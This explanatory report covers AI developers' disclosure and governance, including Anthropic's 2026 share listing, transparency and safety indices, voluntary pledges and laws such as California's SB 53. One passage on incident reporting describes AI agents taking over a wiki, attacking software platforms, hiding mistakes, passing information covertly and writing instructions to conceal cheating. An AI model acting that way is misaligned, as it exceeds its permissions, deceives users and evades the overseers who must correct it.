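NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warned investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for its public purpose, even if this reduces near-term shareholder value. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports a second warning that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders. The founders' votes may also block a takeover that shareholders want. Anthropic gives no assurance that it will achieve its purpose.

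Anthropic's risk factors fill 93 of the document's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's prospectus, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. They include AI systems that take harmful actions without human intervention and research that advances faster than the company can evaluate new models.

These warnings will make it hard for shareholders to argue that Anthropic misled them if it later delays a profitable model. Publishing them therefore reduces the company's legal risk in keeping its promise. This benefit requires only that investors had the chance to read about the company's purpose, even if they dislike it.

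But a document for investors describes risks from an investor's point of view. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus to cover them. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, to sound as much like a normal company as it can. If he is right, the legal duty to inform investors led Anthropic to describe its governance more fully but its goals in more muted terms.

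According to the prospectus, Anthropic has also pledged at least 5 per cent of its stock to the public benefit fund, and its founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. If that wealth consists mostly of their 10 per cent stake, the two pledges together cover about 13 per cent of the company. They are far more specific than a promise to benefit humanity, but they leave about 87 per cent to other owners. A rival developer would therefore have only modest reason to feel that Anthropic's success was also its own.

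### What investors paid

Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share. Demand was strong enough for it to offer about 19 per cent more shares, 980 million in all, and still charge $83. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a stock-market debut, compared with SpaceX's $75 billion in June. A private sale to other companies brought Anthropic's total to $107.3 billion.

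Trading began on 19 November 2026. The shares opened at $111.50, reached $115 and closed at $97.17, which was 17 per cent above the offer price. That is close to the average first-day rise for American listings since 1980, according to figures kept by the economist Jay Ritter.

Published valuations differ mainly in which shares they count:

| | Price per share | Value of outstanding shares | Value including stock options and other unissued shares |
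|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | $83.00 | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| First-day close | $97.17 | $1.3 trillion | $1.8 trillion |

The newsletter Transformer's figure of $1.3 trillion on 20 November matches the value of outstanding shares at the first close.

This showed great confidence in Anthropic as an investment, but it doesn't show that investors paid for the mission. They couldn't buy shares in the same business without its public purpose, so there is no second price to compare.

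Many buyers also had other reasons. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that funds that track stock-market indexes, and so buy whatever is in them, would buy up to 30 per cent of the shares on offer by the end of the year. An analyst told the same paper that some investors may not have wanted to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company. The chance was rare because Anthropic was the first frontier developer to list its shares.

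The private buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. They paid $26 billion, almost a quarter of the total. All of them make chips or memory or rent out computing power, so they benefit when Anthropic grows. According to the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic has committed to pay Google $114.5 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion for computing.

#### Looking for a premium or a discount

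Before the sale, analysts discussed the governance structure mostly as a possible drawback for investors. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's legal duty to balance profit with its purpose could lead some investors to value the shares less. The research firm PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0, but expected the prospectus to move it to between 5.5 and 8.5. PitchBook didn't yet know whether the founders would have special voting rights or whether the trust would keep its status. It evidently saw much more room for governance disclosure to disappoint investors than to please them.

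The final price was above the planned range, so any discount for Anthropic's stated purpose wasn't large enough to spoil the sale. A moderate discount would be impossible to detect. In early October, prospective buyers put a fair valuation at up to $2 trillion, according to The Paypers. They lowered this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances. After technology shares fell sharply on 5 November, discussions moved to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion. Anthropic's stated purpose did not change during those weeks, and a 5 per cent effect from it in either direction would have been about $75 billion, which is small next to swings of several hundred billion.

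Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI doesn't show a premium for disclosure either. OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation with a published mission, but it hasn't issued a prospectus and so has disclosed less about its finances and control. It was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or 25 times its annualised revenue of $50 billion. Anthropic's offer price valued it at about 18.5 times its annualised revenue of $81 billion, and its first closing price at about 22 times. The comparison is rough because the two companies may count revenue differently, investors may expect them to grow at different rates, and investors had yet to accept OpenAI's target valuation.

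Other developers have raised large sums while publishing much less:

- SpaceX, which owns an AI developer, raised almost as much as Anthropic in its own listing, at a valuation of about $1.75 trillion. Its investors accepted Musk's control without an independent trust or a comparable legal duty to the public.
- Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion. Its website gave one goal, a safe superintelligence, and almost nothing about who controlled the company.
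- Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion the same year before it had released a product.

Investors in private companies usually see confidential documents, so they may have known a good deal about how these developers were run. But developers clearly did not need public disclosure to raise billions. Safe Superintelligence complicates any simple conclusion because its stated goal is both very short and widely attractive. Its investors may have liked the goal, or they may have been backing Sutskever, whose research record was far better known than his company's governance.

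#### How a mission can raise the price indirectly

Some investors mention a developer's mission. In a funding announcement published by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, Neil Mehta of the investment firm Greenoaks praised how Anthropic's culture, mission and "commercial momentum" reinforced one another. He linked this to researchers and engineers who believed their work was the most important they would ever do. Marc Stad of Dragoneer, another investor, spoke only about technology and its commercial prospects. Both were congratulating a company whose shares they owned, so their remarks are weak evidence of why they invested.

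Mehta's explanation is plausible, though, and it doesn't require investors to care about humanity's long-term benefit. Suppose they expect the public purpose to cost Anthropic 5 per cent of its future profits but also to attract staff who raise profits by 15 per cent. Profits would then be about 9 per cent higher than without the purpose, and a purely self-interested investor would pay more for the company.

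Support of this kind gives a developer money to hire people and buy computing power, but it depends on the developer's purpose staying profitable. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come if public benefit becomes costly. The few earlier public benefit corporations on the stock market, including the glasses maker Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are much smaller and offer little guidance.

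Anthropic's listing makes that test easier to observe, because the market now prices the company every trading day. If Anthropic delayed a model for safety reasons and its shares fell by much less than the expected loss of profit, some investors would be valuing caution, though perhaps for selfish reasons, such as fear that an accident would destroy the business. If the shares fell by the full amount, investors would be treating the company's purpose purely as a cost. They couldn't outvote the founders, but a lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and pay staff in shares.

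## Audits of what developers publish and whether they keep to it

Job applicants, customers and investors seldom have time to compare a developer's documents with its conduct. Several outside groups do part of this work for them by scoring what developers publish and, less often, whether they keep their promises. Most of the points are for information about models, data and tests. Readers can therefore learn little from a company's total score about its goals or who controls it, and need to look separately at the few questions on those subjects.

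### Stanford's transparency index

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that people can adapt to many uses. Researchers at Stanford and other universities created *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) to promote responsible business practices and public accountability among the companies that build these models. The index scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions, each worth one point. The questions cover what the company discloses about the resources used to build its main model, the model itself, and the model's distribution and use.

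| Edition | Companies | Where the information came from | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports by the companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports by seven companies; researchers' own searches for the other six | 41 | 95 |

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the progress made in 2024 has reversed. But only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and 36 were modified, merged or split versions of old ones. Some were deliberately made harder. For example, a company could previously earn a point with a vague description of what its model could do, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. It is therefore unclear how much of the 17-point fall in scores came from the harder questions.

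Some of the decline in disclosure is real, though. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Its total score still rose from 25 in the first edition to 66 in the third, so a developer's score can rise even though it has stopped publishing some information.

IBM scored highest in 2025, with 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from a high one. If so, the people whose support Bostrom had in mind do not reward transparency enough for the leading developers to compete on it.

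Only four of the 100 questions deal directly with governance:

- how the company organises the employees who build and release its model
- whether an internal or external body reviews important issues before release
- whether the company has published a policy to protect whistleblowers
- what commitments it has made to governments

Two more come close. One covers how a developer divides its computing power among its teams, which could show whether it gives safety research as much as it promised. The other covers the levels of risk at which it would hold back a model. None covers the company's purpose, who elects its board or who can overrule its chief executive. Anthropic could therefore publish hundreds of pages on those subjects, as it did in its 2026 share filing, and gain few or no points.

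Most companies did not disclose even their internal organisation. Only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer published an organisation chart for the teams responsible for their main model. All three sell mainly to businesses, and none is a frontier developer.

Two researchers independently scored every company on every question and agreed 89 per cent of the time, so the scoring is fairly reliable. Companies could then correct or add to their entries, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average and by 19 for AI21 Labs. The index therefore partly measures how much work a company is willing to do for it. This makes Anthropic's score harder to compare with OpenAI's, because only OpenAI submitted a report.

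For the six companies that sent no report, the researchers also had an AI agent search for published information. On average, the agent found relevant material the researchers had missed on 13 questions per company, and missed material they had found on eight. Since paid specialists overlooked this much, an engineer choosing between two job offers will probably overlook more.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

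The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reflects experts' opinions of each company more than a count of its disclosures. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies, and the institute averaged their grades.

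| Company | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Information sharing | Whistleblowing policy (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | B | B+ | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | B− | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C− | B− | 5.6 |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | D+ | D+ | 4.7 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | D | 0.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | D | 0.5 |
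| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | D | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D− | 0.0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D− | 0.5 |

The governance grade is based on four indicators, three of them about whistleblowing. The fourth is about whether the company's legal structure and mandate would let it put safety ahead of profit. For six of the nine companies, the evidence on this indicator is little more than the words "for-profit company".

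For Anthropic, the reviewers relied largely on the company's own 2023 description of its trust, in which the company said the trustees would eventually choose a majority of the board. They gave Anthropic a B, the best governance grade in the table, before the October share filing showed that the trust can choose only three of the seven directors on its own.

xAI became a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023, with a stated purpose of benefiting society and the environment. It dropped that status in May 2024 without announcing the change, but still described itself as a benefit corporation in court filings as late as May 2025. Anyone could have checked its corporate charter, but the change became widely known only when journalists reported it.

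#### Policies for whistleblowers

Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a full whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute scored all nine companies on 29 features of a good policy, such as anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. Google scored almost as high as Anthropic without publishing a policy, mainly because it described its arrangements in the institute's survey.

All nine companies scored zero for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work and for continuing to watch for retaliation after an investigation ends. Outsiders can therefore read what two companies promise their staff but can't find out how many people have used the systems or what happened to them. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. Enforcing that agreement makes Meta's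 other promises harder to believe.

#### What the index includes about goals

No indicator is devoted to mission statements. The closest one covers documents that set out how a developer wants its AI models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec runs to about 28,000 words and went through six dated versions between May 2024 and December 2025. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Meta has promised a similar document, and the other six companies have published nothing detailed.

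These documents describe a model's goals, which may differ from those of the company that trains it, but they can still matter to the company's rivals. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic. A competitor who believed that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse would have less to fear from Anthropic's success, and so would be less hostile to the company. The competitor would need independent tests of the model to believe this, since the text is easy to write.

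#### How far to trust the grades

Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of A and F. Small gaps, like the 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, aren't meaningful. The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

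Two of the indicators depend on a company's dealings with the institute. One records whether the company answered the institute's survey, and the other records whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on superintelligence until certain conditions are met. A developer could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute's politics. A company that tests its models carefully but publishes nothing will also get a poor grade, much as a negligent one would.

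### Ratings of safety frameworks

A safety framework sets out which risks a developer tests for, the thresholds at which it acts and what it then does. SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, rates these documents in more detail than either index. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues applied 65 criteria, drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to the frameworks of 12 companies. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent.

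The Future of Life Institute borrows SaferAI's four headings (identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process) but leaves the grading to its own experts. Their comments on the fourth heading come closest to governance disclosure, because they concern who can stop a release:

- OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group.
- Google DeepMind doesn't make clear which internal body could halt a release against the wishes of its executives.
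- Meta's framework gives the board no specified power over releases.
- xAI names nobody with the authority to decide.

A rival would learn more from OpenAI's framework than from Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI's states clearly who makes the final decision. The reviewers were judging the quality of the arrangements, however, and criticised both companies. If a rating penalises a frank but unwelcome answer as heavily as a vague one, companies have a reason to be vague. Rating clarity and quality separately would avoid this.

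### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and by the following summer a total of 16 had joined. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, reporting their capabilities and helping people recognise AI-generated content. None concerned a company's own goals or who controlled it.

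*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies on public evidence that they had done what they promised. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and 11 of them had published nothing about this by the end of 2024.

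These percentages measure how much a company has disclosed, which may be less than it has done. A developer with excellent security, for example, may prefer not to describe it. But Wan and colleagues argue that companies can disclose enough to earn a point on security with little or no risk, and Anthropic and Google did so even though both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Most of the 11 companies therefore chose secrecy, and outsiders could not tell whether they had kept their promise.

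The second set of promises came from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where companies agreed to publish a safety framework. Twenty companies eventually signed, and 12 had published a framework by the end of 2025, or 60 per cent. The record of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index is slightly better:

| Company | Signed in Seoul | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | Yes | Yes |
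| Mistral, Z.ai | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | No | No |

Five of the seven signatories had therefore kept the promise to publish, and neither of the non-signatories had published a framework. This is consistent with the promise having an effect, but companies that already intended to publish had the least reason to refuse to sign. Z.ai's chief executive signed the statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, which was much less work than publishing a framework, but the company has not published the framework it promised.

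Publication was also the easiest promise to keep. The signatories had promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. The reviewers found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, in some cases making them depend on what competitors do. All four had kept the promise to publish. The only other company that had, xAI, has thresholds but no procedure that links them to release decisions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the findings as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put anything durable in its place.

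To measure whether companies keep their commitments, auditors need to save each version of a document and score the later versions against the first. A tracker that only counts published frameworks would miss changes between versions.

### Publishing some of the truth

OpenAI had the best score on the White House commitments, but in 2026 it still chose which failures to disclose. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had taken over a dormant German wiki that spring, and that company officials had known and decided not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported (Reuters, carried by The Standard, 2026).

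Reporters were already looking for such cases because OpenAI's agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI also acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the RubyGems software repository, only after outsiders had made them public.

On 16 September OpenAI announced that it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and released six. The cases included models that hid mistakes from users, uploaded files to the internet so that they could cite them, and used websites to pass information to one another. In one case, an unreleased model produced instructions for an agent to ignore OpenAI's rules and conceal its cheating. These are serious admissions that a company seeking only good publicity would be unlikely to publish.

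OpenAI called the reports an initial set, not a comprehensive account of known cases, and warned that they do not show how often such behaviour occurs or how severe it can be. Under the new process, any employee can flag an incident, but OpenAI's own safety and alignment teams decide whether it should be made public.

Readers can't interpret the six reports without knowing how many cases staff flagged, which could be six or six hundred. OpenAI could fix much of this by publishing that number, how many cases it investigated, and why it didn't publish the rest. An outside auditor could check the numbers without every case being made public.

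Selective reporting also makes a company's silence less reassuring. Suppose a developer has a serious incident in half of all quarters, never reports one voluntarily, and outsiders discover one in five. In a quarter with no news, the chance that it is hiding an incident is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or 44 per cent, only slightly below the 50 per cent a reader would have assumed before the quarter began. A developer that reports everything would deserve far more trust in a quiet quarter, but readers have no reason to give it that trust if they can't distinguish it from one that hides incidents.

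Other companies' reports can be selective by design. In September 2026 Anthropic published a threat report on misuse of its models, including a case involving a surveillance system in Mali that covered about 25 million SIM cards. The report describes threats that Anthropic disrupted, so readers can't tell from it how many the company failed to notice. It can help governments and other developers recognise similar misuse, but it is weak evidence of how well Anthropic prevents it.

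#### Canada's register

In November 2025 Canada published its first list of the AI systems used by federal institutions, which made it possible to study partial disclosure on a larger scale. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed what officials had written and what they had left out in all 409 entries.

Of the systems in the register, 86 per cent were for internal use. The entries gave a fair amount of technical detail, including who had built each system, but about a quarter didn't specify what data it used. Few explained how staff learned to use a system or recognise its mistakes. Entries for pilot projects often mentioned uncertainty, whereas those for established systems tended to emphasise speed and accuracy, even for difficult tasks such as checking identity documents. Only 42 of the more than 200 federal institutions appear in the register, and readers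 can't tell whether the rest use no AI or just didn't report it.

Das and colleagues conclude that such a register risks offering "visibility without contestability". A citizen can see that a system exists, but not which official had the final say or how to challenge the result. They argue that this could turn accountability into a performance of compliance.

Their study makes a good case that important information is missing, but it doesn't show that anyone mistook the register for real accountability. They read the entries without interviewing officials or citizens, and their coding depended on their interpretation. Canada had no list at all before the register, which researchers and journalists can now use to ask better questions.

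AI developers tend to disclose that a committee, policy or reporting channel exists, but not how often anyone used it or whether it ever changed a decision. The zero scores for measuring the effectiveness of whistleblowing systems are an example. The most useful single fact about a safety committee would be how many releases it had delayed.

### Whether scoring changes behaviour

The best evidence that scores influence developers comes from the second edition of Stanford's index, which used the same 100 questions as the first, seven months later. Companies wrote reports for it that made new information public on an average of 16.6 questions, and every company that took part in both editions disclosed something new. The companies were answering the researchers' questions, so the new disclosures can't be a coincidence.

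Some of the gains required no change in conduct. Several companies improved their disclosure about the people who produce training data by clarifying that they used no such workers, which is still information. Other companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used, which competitors might well want to know.

The effect also seems to have faded. For the third edition, the researchers contacted 23 companies, and only seven agreed to write a report, half as many as the year before. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said its team was too busy. When scoring is voluntary, a company that expects a bad result can refuse to take part, leaving the scorer with only what the company has already published.

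Security disclosures improved more clearly. At the end of 2024, 5 of the 16 companies that had made the White House commitments had published something about how they protected model weights. By the 2025 edition of the index, 8 of 13 companies had explained their measures, which Wan and colleagues attribute partly to new disclosures made for the index. The two groups of companies differ, so the rise from 31 to 62 per cent is only a rough comparison.

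The Future of Life Institute's grades have also risen since the first edition in 2024. A forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, quotes a magazine account in which Anthropic got the highest grade, a C, and the other five companies got D+ or lower, including Meta, which failed. By July 2026, Anthropic had a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a C, and Meta had a D+.

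Meta's improvement could be a response to its failing grade, but the company had also changed its AI leadership and published a fuller safety framework as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. The effect of audits on whistleblowing policies is also hard to isolate. The institute reported in mid-2025 that only OpenAI had published its policy in full. Anthropic has since done the same, but a California law on reporting channels took effect in between.

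Companies can also raise their grades by cooperating with the scorer. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), an announcement from the institute, reports that five leading companies took part in the institute's survey for the first time in the winter 2025 edition. In the next edition, xAI didn't respond and fell from fourth place to seventh. The reviewers had many other complaints about xAI, so the missing survey may have contributed little to the drop.

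To distinguish real change from gaming, a scorer could announce a random half of its questions a year ahead and keep the other half secret. If companies improved only on the announced questions, they would be preparing for the test. If they improved on both halves, they would probably have become more open overall, although a new law could also raise both scores.

The evidence so far indicates that scoring companies gets them to publish more facts and sometimes more policies. Even a real rise in disclosure wouldn't establish that development had become safer, and neither index has shown that a company delayed a release or tested a model for longer because of its score.

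### Choosing a reader first

Partnership on AI, a membership body, wants companies to design their disclosures around the people who will read them. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) make the case in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*. Wallace leads the partnership's work on corporate governance and Allison-Hope is a consultant to it, so both have an interest in the recommendations they discuss.

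They argue that one document can't serve every reader, because readers make different decisions and need different facts. Investors want to know about risks to a company's finances, governments about effects on society, campaigners about harm to people, and researchers about the safety of the technology. A model's benchmark results, for example, may help a researcher but be of little use to an investor.

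Allison-Hope and Wallace take their second principle from financial reporting, where information is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence a reader's decision. They think readers usually learn more from an account of where the main risks lie, and who in management and on the board is responsible for them, than from the descriptions of programmes and practices that companies often give. They also want companies to report on a fixed schedule and in a standard format, so that readers can compare years and companies.

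By this standard, OpenAI's six incident reports are accurate enough to be interesting but can't yet be used to compare developers, because no other developer uses the same categories. Most charters and mission statements do worse, because they have no fixed schedule or format and a company can revise them whenever it likes.

The paper draws on decades of work in sustainability reporting but offers no data on whether better reports made companies behave better. If the company decides what is material to each reader, it can also leave out whatever it would prefer that reader not to ask about, a risk the paper doesn't discuss. OpenAI made a judgement of this kind about the German wiki. To reduce this risk, readers, or someone acting for them, would need a say in choosing the questions.

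Their examples of readers also leave out rival developers, whose reactions matter most to the pressure claim. Before relying on a published promise, a competitor would want to know what triggers it, who decides whether the trigger has been met, who can change the text, and how much notice they must give. OpenAI's Charter, for instance, doesn't specify who would judge whether a rival project qualifies for the promised help, and it leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. Stanford's 100 questions and the institute's 37 indicators don't directly cover any of these points, though an auditor could answer most of them in a few days from a company's charter and bylaws.

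## Disclosure required by law

A developer that expects a bad score can decline to answer an index's questions. A legal requirement to disclose removes that option and also changes what a company loses by disclosing information.

Suppose two developers can each publish their safety-test results. If only one publishes, customers see its failures but not its rival's, so it loses 4 units and the rival gains 4. If both publish, customers can compare them fairly, and each gains 1 from greater public confidence. If neither publishes, nothing changes. Each developer does better by withholding its results whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both published. If the expected penalty for withholding is more than 4, each does better by publishing whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to wait for the other to go first.

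A duty to publish doesn't make the text true, so the law also needs a penalty for false statements. With both in place, a careless developer has to choose between publishing a weak policy, which readers can recognise as weak, and publishing a strong one, which it may be penalised for breaking. While disclosure is voluntary, the developer can avoid this choice by publishing nothing.

Disclosure laws don't cover every developer. If a strong competitor is abroad or just below the size threshold, companies that comply still have a rival that discloses nothing.

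### What California's SB 53 requires

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and set up an expert group. The group's *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Newsom then signed a narrower bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 without SB 1047's outside audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

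The act applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Heavier duties fall on large developers, which are those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI legislation, contains these main reporting duties:

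| Duty | Who must comply | Who receives the information | Kind of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | The public | Mostly conduct, some governance |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | All covered developers | The public | Capability; conduct for large developers |
| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, normally every three months | Large developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Conduct and capability |
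| Report a critical safety incident within 15 days | All covered developers | The same office, in confidence | Conduct |
| Report an incident that puts life in imminent danger within 24 hours | All covered developers | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Conduct |

The framework must describe the developer's approach to each of ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could become catastrophic, the use of outside assessors, the protection of model weights, and the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. The descriptions can be vague, and the act doesn't set the thresholds or require any particular safeguard.

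A smaller developer's transparency report can be little more than a product description, giving the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and explain the extent to which outsiders took part. Companies may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

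On governance, SB 53 requires a company to disclose only the internal practices that ensure it carries out its framework. The company doesn't have to publish its purpose, its owners or who elects its board. A rival could therefore read a fully compliant document without learning whether the company means to share the benefits of advanced AI.

SB 53 also keeps the most sensitive information about capabilities from rivals, because only state officials receive the summaries of internal use. In the 2013 race model, this is often safer. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model of a continuing race, firms need to see one another's hidden capabilities to sustain restraint, and the act doesn't help them see these.

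#### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 prohibits retaliation against covered employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to their officers and directors every quarter.

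But a "covered employee" is only someone whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. An engineer on a product team who notices that colleagues have skipped a test may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.

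A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or report what the act requires, makes a materially false statement about its risks or its compliance, or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for this penalty. A false statement is exempt if it was reasonable and made in good faith. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller developers, so they face no fine for ignoring their duties under the act.

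The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a frontier developer. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes. A long breach could count as many violations, and a public lawsuit would probably do more damage than the fine. Even so, the penalty alone would have little effect on a company's decision whether to delay a valuable release for another month of tests.

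### Rules in Europe, New York and Illinois

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators much stronger powers over the largest general-purpose models. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice published in 2025. Its signatories maintain a safety framework, review it at least once a year and send every update to the Commission's AI Office within five business days. Much of this information goes to officials, so the European system relies less on public scrutiny than California's does.

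New York passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. It resembles SB 53 but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows penalties up to $3 million for repeat violations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how it works in practice.

Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes as the first American law to require outside safety auditors. Auditors address the main weakness of published frameworks, which is that readers usually can't tell whether the company follows them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among the state bills, which mainly require developers to publish and implement safety frameworks. That consensus doesn't include disclosure of a developer's goals or of who ultimately controls it.

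### The first year of SB 53

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded that it was too early to assess in detail how SB 53 and the European rules would affect risk management or actual harm. Most of the evidence since then concerns documents rather than these effects.

Companies published the frameworks that California's law required. Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill, released a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its older safety policy. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), Meta's 2026 framework contained 57 commitments that its previous version lacked. Meta also had to satisfy European rules, so these additions can't all be attributed to California's law.

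#### Changes that readers can't see

Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu examined whether readers can learn what changed from a company's own account of a revision. He collected the public frameworks of 12 developers and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions. He counted a change as material if it altered how the commitment bound the company, for instance by covering fewer models or replacing "must" with "may".

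Companies published accounts of eight of these revisions, which contained 392 material changes. For 64 per cent of the changes, the accounts didn't show both which commitment had changed and in which direction. About half of those changes were partly visible because the accounts mentioned the general subject, but 30 per cent of all the changes weren't covered even in general terms.

Across all 12 revisions, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. Seventy per cent of the weakening changes were hard to identify from the companies' accounts, compared with 52 per cent of the strengthening changes. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" AI research from its 2020–2024 rate. It deleted the figure and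 the dates, while its announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

The share of hard-to-identify changes was 60 per cent in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67 per cent in the five after it. There is no sign that the law improved openness, though eight revisions are too few to show that openness declined. The legal duty to follow a framework also didn't visibly lead companies to loosen their promises faster. Weakening made up 78 per cent of changes to existing commitments before the law and 72 per cent afterwards.

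xAI published no account of any kind for its June 2026 revision, in which Zhu counted 44 material changes. Whether that broke SB 53 would depend partly on what the law means by a "material modification" of a whole framework, which it doesn't define.

These percentages are approximate. Language models did the first round of coding and all the independent checks, and they often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. They agreed much better on whether the account had pointed to the change at all, so the 30 per cent figure is more reliable than the 64 per cent. Zhu also warns that a missing explanation isn't evidence that a company meant to hide anything.

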